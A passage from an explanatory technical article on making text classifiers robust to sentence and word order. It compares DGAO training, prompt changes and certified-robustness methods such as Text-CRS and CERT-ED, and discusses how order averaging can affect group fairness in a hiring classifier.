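Training then reinforces a correct answer equally whether or not the model was right in the other orderings. The paper presents the first term as a reward for stability, but at this setting any gain in stability must come from rewarding correct answers across all the orderings. DGAO still differs from GRPO, a common method that compares answers only within each question. When all eight answers are correct, DGAO reinforces them and GRPO does not.

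Giving more weight to the first term can be counterproductive. Suppose a batch has two questions, and the model is right in all eight orderings of one and four orderings of the other, so b is 0.75. With α = 0.8, a correct answer to the second question has an advantage of 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so training would discourage it. This may help explain Chu and colleagues' results on SearchQA, where raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increased consistency from 84.7% to 87.5% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8%.

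The researchers compared DGAO with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on eight shuffled copies. They reordered worked examples or documents, not the sentences within a classified text. The table shows accuracy, then consistency, for Llama 3.2 3B. Consistency is the average share of the eight orderings that give the most common answer.

| Task | Unit moved | Ordinary | Shuffled copies | DGAO |
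|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | worked examples | 89.5, 99.1 | 87.6, 99.1 | 90.6, 99.1 |
| SearchQA, questions | documents | 58.7, 81.2 | 56.3, 86.5 | 62.5, 84.7 |
| SQuAD v2, questions | documents | 73.7, 89.0 | 58.1, 82.6 | 75.4, 89.6 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | worked examples | 22.9, 56.8 | 14.4, 58.0 | 23.2, 58.5 |

Across 15 combinations of three small models and five datasets, shuffled copies raised consistency by an average of 2.7 points but lowered accuracy by 4.8. DGAO raised accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency by only 0.9, so it is better described as a way to improve accuracy than as a solution to order sensitivity.

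The comparison may also be unfair to training with shuffled copies. Ordinary fine-tuning went through 2,000 examples three times, while training with shuffled copies went through eight versions of each example three times. The model therefore trained on each question 24 times, which could cause overfitting regardless of sentence order. Matching the number of training steps would show how much of the lost accuracy came from the shuffling.

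A model with high consistency can still change its predictions on many inputs. On SST2, the DGAO model's consistency was 99.14%. With eight orderings and two labels, its any-flip rate (the share of inputs whose predicted label changes in at least one ordering) could be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.9%, depending on how the disagreements were distributed.

In one test, training with DGAO took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. DGAO adds no computation when the model is in use.

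### Changing the prompt

Asking a model to ignore order is much easier than retraining it, but it seems to have little effect. When Chu and colleagues added "please do not consider the order of text when answering" to the prompt, consistency changed by less than a quarter of a point on each of the five datasets.

Paruchuri and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt that made the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. The table shows how this prompt changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's any-flip rate over six orderings.

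| Test | Content | Unit moved | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | text | passages | 30% → 18% |
| MMLU-Pro | text | answer options | 10% → 9% |
| CommonsenseQA | text | answer options | 6% → 7% |
| MathVision | images and text | answer options | 29% → 29% |

The improvement on medical text did not transfer to visual mathematics or to the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, whose flip rate rose from 26% to 30% on the medical questions and stayed at 35% on the visual ones. Each test used only 50 or 100 questions, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

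The type of content may not fully explain the difference. The medical test moved passages and the visual test moved answer options, so the prompt might work better on passages than on options. The two text tests that moved options don't show whether this is true, because their flip rates were already low.

Combining remedies by adding a step that reconciled several answers raised the flip rate on the medical questions from 18% to 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 30% to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. More reasoning helped on hard questions. Raising the reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on the medical questions from 41% to 28%, but on MMLU-Pro the rate stayed roughly between 8% and 12%.

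### Certificates for reordered words

Tests can only find flips among the orderings they try. A certificate is a proof that no edit of a given type and size will change the label of a particular text. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, developed one for word reordering, using a method called randomised smoothing:

1. Divide the word positions into groups of λ and shuffle the words within each group.
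2. Classify many such shuffled copies and use the most common label.
3. Calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of that label and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.

The certified radius is then

RAD = λ(p_A − p_B)

A reordering cannot change the label if the words move no more than RAD places in total. Each certificate was computed from 100,000 shuffled copies of the text and holds with at least 99.9% confidence.

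Suppose a review has 200 words, λ is 100, p_A is 0.90 and p_B is 0.10. The radius is 100 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 80. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one place, for a total of 2, so the certificate covers 40 separate swaps. Exchanging two neighbouring ten-word sentences moves 20 words by ten places each, for a total of 200, so the certificate doesn't cover even one exchange.

Swapping neighbouring passages of a and b words moves the words a total of 2ab places. Moving a ten-word sentence past 50 other words therefore adds up to 1,000 places. The radius can't exceed λ, which can't exceed the length of the input, so the formula can't certify sentence moves of any substantial size.

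The formula doesn't capture the case where the method completely shuffles all the words of the text. Every reordering of the text then leads to the same distribution of shuffled copies, so the smoothed classifier is invariant to all word and sentence moves, as it is when averaging over all orderings. But it can no longer distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

Heavy shuffling had little effect on accuracy in the study's tasks, which were classifying news by topic and reviews as positive or negative. In these tasks, word choice alone is often enough to identify the label. At the strongest setting, BERT's certified accuracy was 94.4% on news, 93.8% on Amazon reviews and 91.8% on film reviews, close to its ordinary accuracy.

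To handle changes in sentence order, it makes more sense to shuffle whole sentences or blocks and use the most common label across all their arrangements. Reordering them can't change that label, but a random sample of arrangements may not identify it. If the classifier labels five sixths of the arrangements "shortlist", a majority vote over 25 random arrangements will almost always give the same label. If it labels only 55% of them "shortlist", the vote will give a different label about 31% of the time.

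### Later certificates

Later work has mostly certified classifiers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced words. This is known as edit distance. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a method that classifies many copies of an input with random parts deleted. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it to text classifiers with more than two labels. If p is the probability of deleting each word, the certified number of edits is

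r = ⌊ log_p ( (2 + p_B − p_A) / 2 ) ⌋

With p = 0.90, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the result is 5.

Edit distance is a better measure of sentence moves than total displacement, because deleting a sentence and inserting it elsewhere takes the same number of edits however far it moves. Moving a sentence of k words takes at most 2k edits. In the CERT-ED experiments, the median certificate covered two to eight edits, depending on the dataset. Eight edits are enough to move the four-word sentence "The front door sticks" anywhere in the landlord's message, but a ten-word sentence could need 20.

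Larger certificates are difficult under this formula. Even if p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, certifying 20 edits requires deleting at least 96.6% of the words, which would leave an average of two words from a 60-word application.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the deletion rate to the length of the text, which increased the median number of texts that a certificate covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit multiplied the number of covered texts by roughly a million to ten million, so this increase would correspond to only about four or five more edits.

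Other recent certificates are no closer to covering sentence moves. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a much faster method for convolutional networks, but its verified accuracy on news topics was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. *CluCERT* (2025) protects language models against word substitutions but not changes of order.

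### Why group bias can remain

A classifier can ignore sentence order completely and still favour one group. In the invented audit with three layouts, group B is 12 points behind when the identity sentence comes first, so averaging the rates over the layouts leaves it 4 points behind. If the employer instead averages each applicant's scores and then applies a threshold, the gap in shortlisting rates could be larger or smaller than 4 points, depending on how many applicants' averages lie near the threshold.

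Sorting could make the bias worse. If the sorting rule always put the identity sentence first, every applicant's text would have the layout that produces the 12-point gap. If it always put the sentence last, the gap would disappear, but the classifier would still respond the same way to group membership stated at the beginning of a text.

Removing flips can even create a gap between groups where none existed. In the earlier example of unequal fragility, both groups had an average shortlisting rate of 60%, but the labels of 10 applicants in group A and 40 in group B depended on order. Suppose these 50 applicants all have average scores just below the threshold. After order averaging, no label depends on order, but none of the 50 is shortlisted, so group A's rate falls to 55% and group B's to 40%.

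### The order of work

The developer should repair the classifier, then repeat the reordering test on texts that were not used to choose the repair. The threshold may also need to change. At a threshold of 0.73, the job application passed in its original order with a score of 0.81, but its average of 0.65 would fail in any order. The developer should choose the new threshold on separate data before any further tests.

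The next step is to measure accuracy on texts where order matters. A useful test set pairs texts such as "The line went dead. An engineer came. The line came back" with the same sentences in reverse, where the two versions have different correct labels. A classifier invariant to every reordering must give both versions the same label, so on a two-label task it gets exactly one of each pair right. An accuracy of 50% on such pairs means that the repair has removed sensitivity to order that the task needs. Restricting the averaging or the shuffled copies to reorderings that preserve the correct label should allow higher accuracy.

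The fairness audit comes last, because the repair and the new threshold can both change who is shortlisted. If the classifier is exactly invariant to moving the identity sentence, the auditor can test each group in one layout and use the saved runs to test more applications. After retraining or averaging over random orderings, some order sensitivity may remain, so the auditor still has to test every group in every position.
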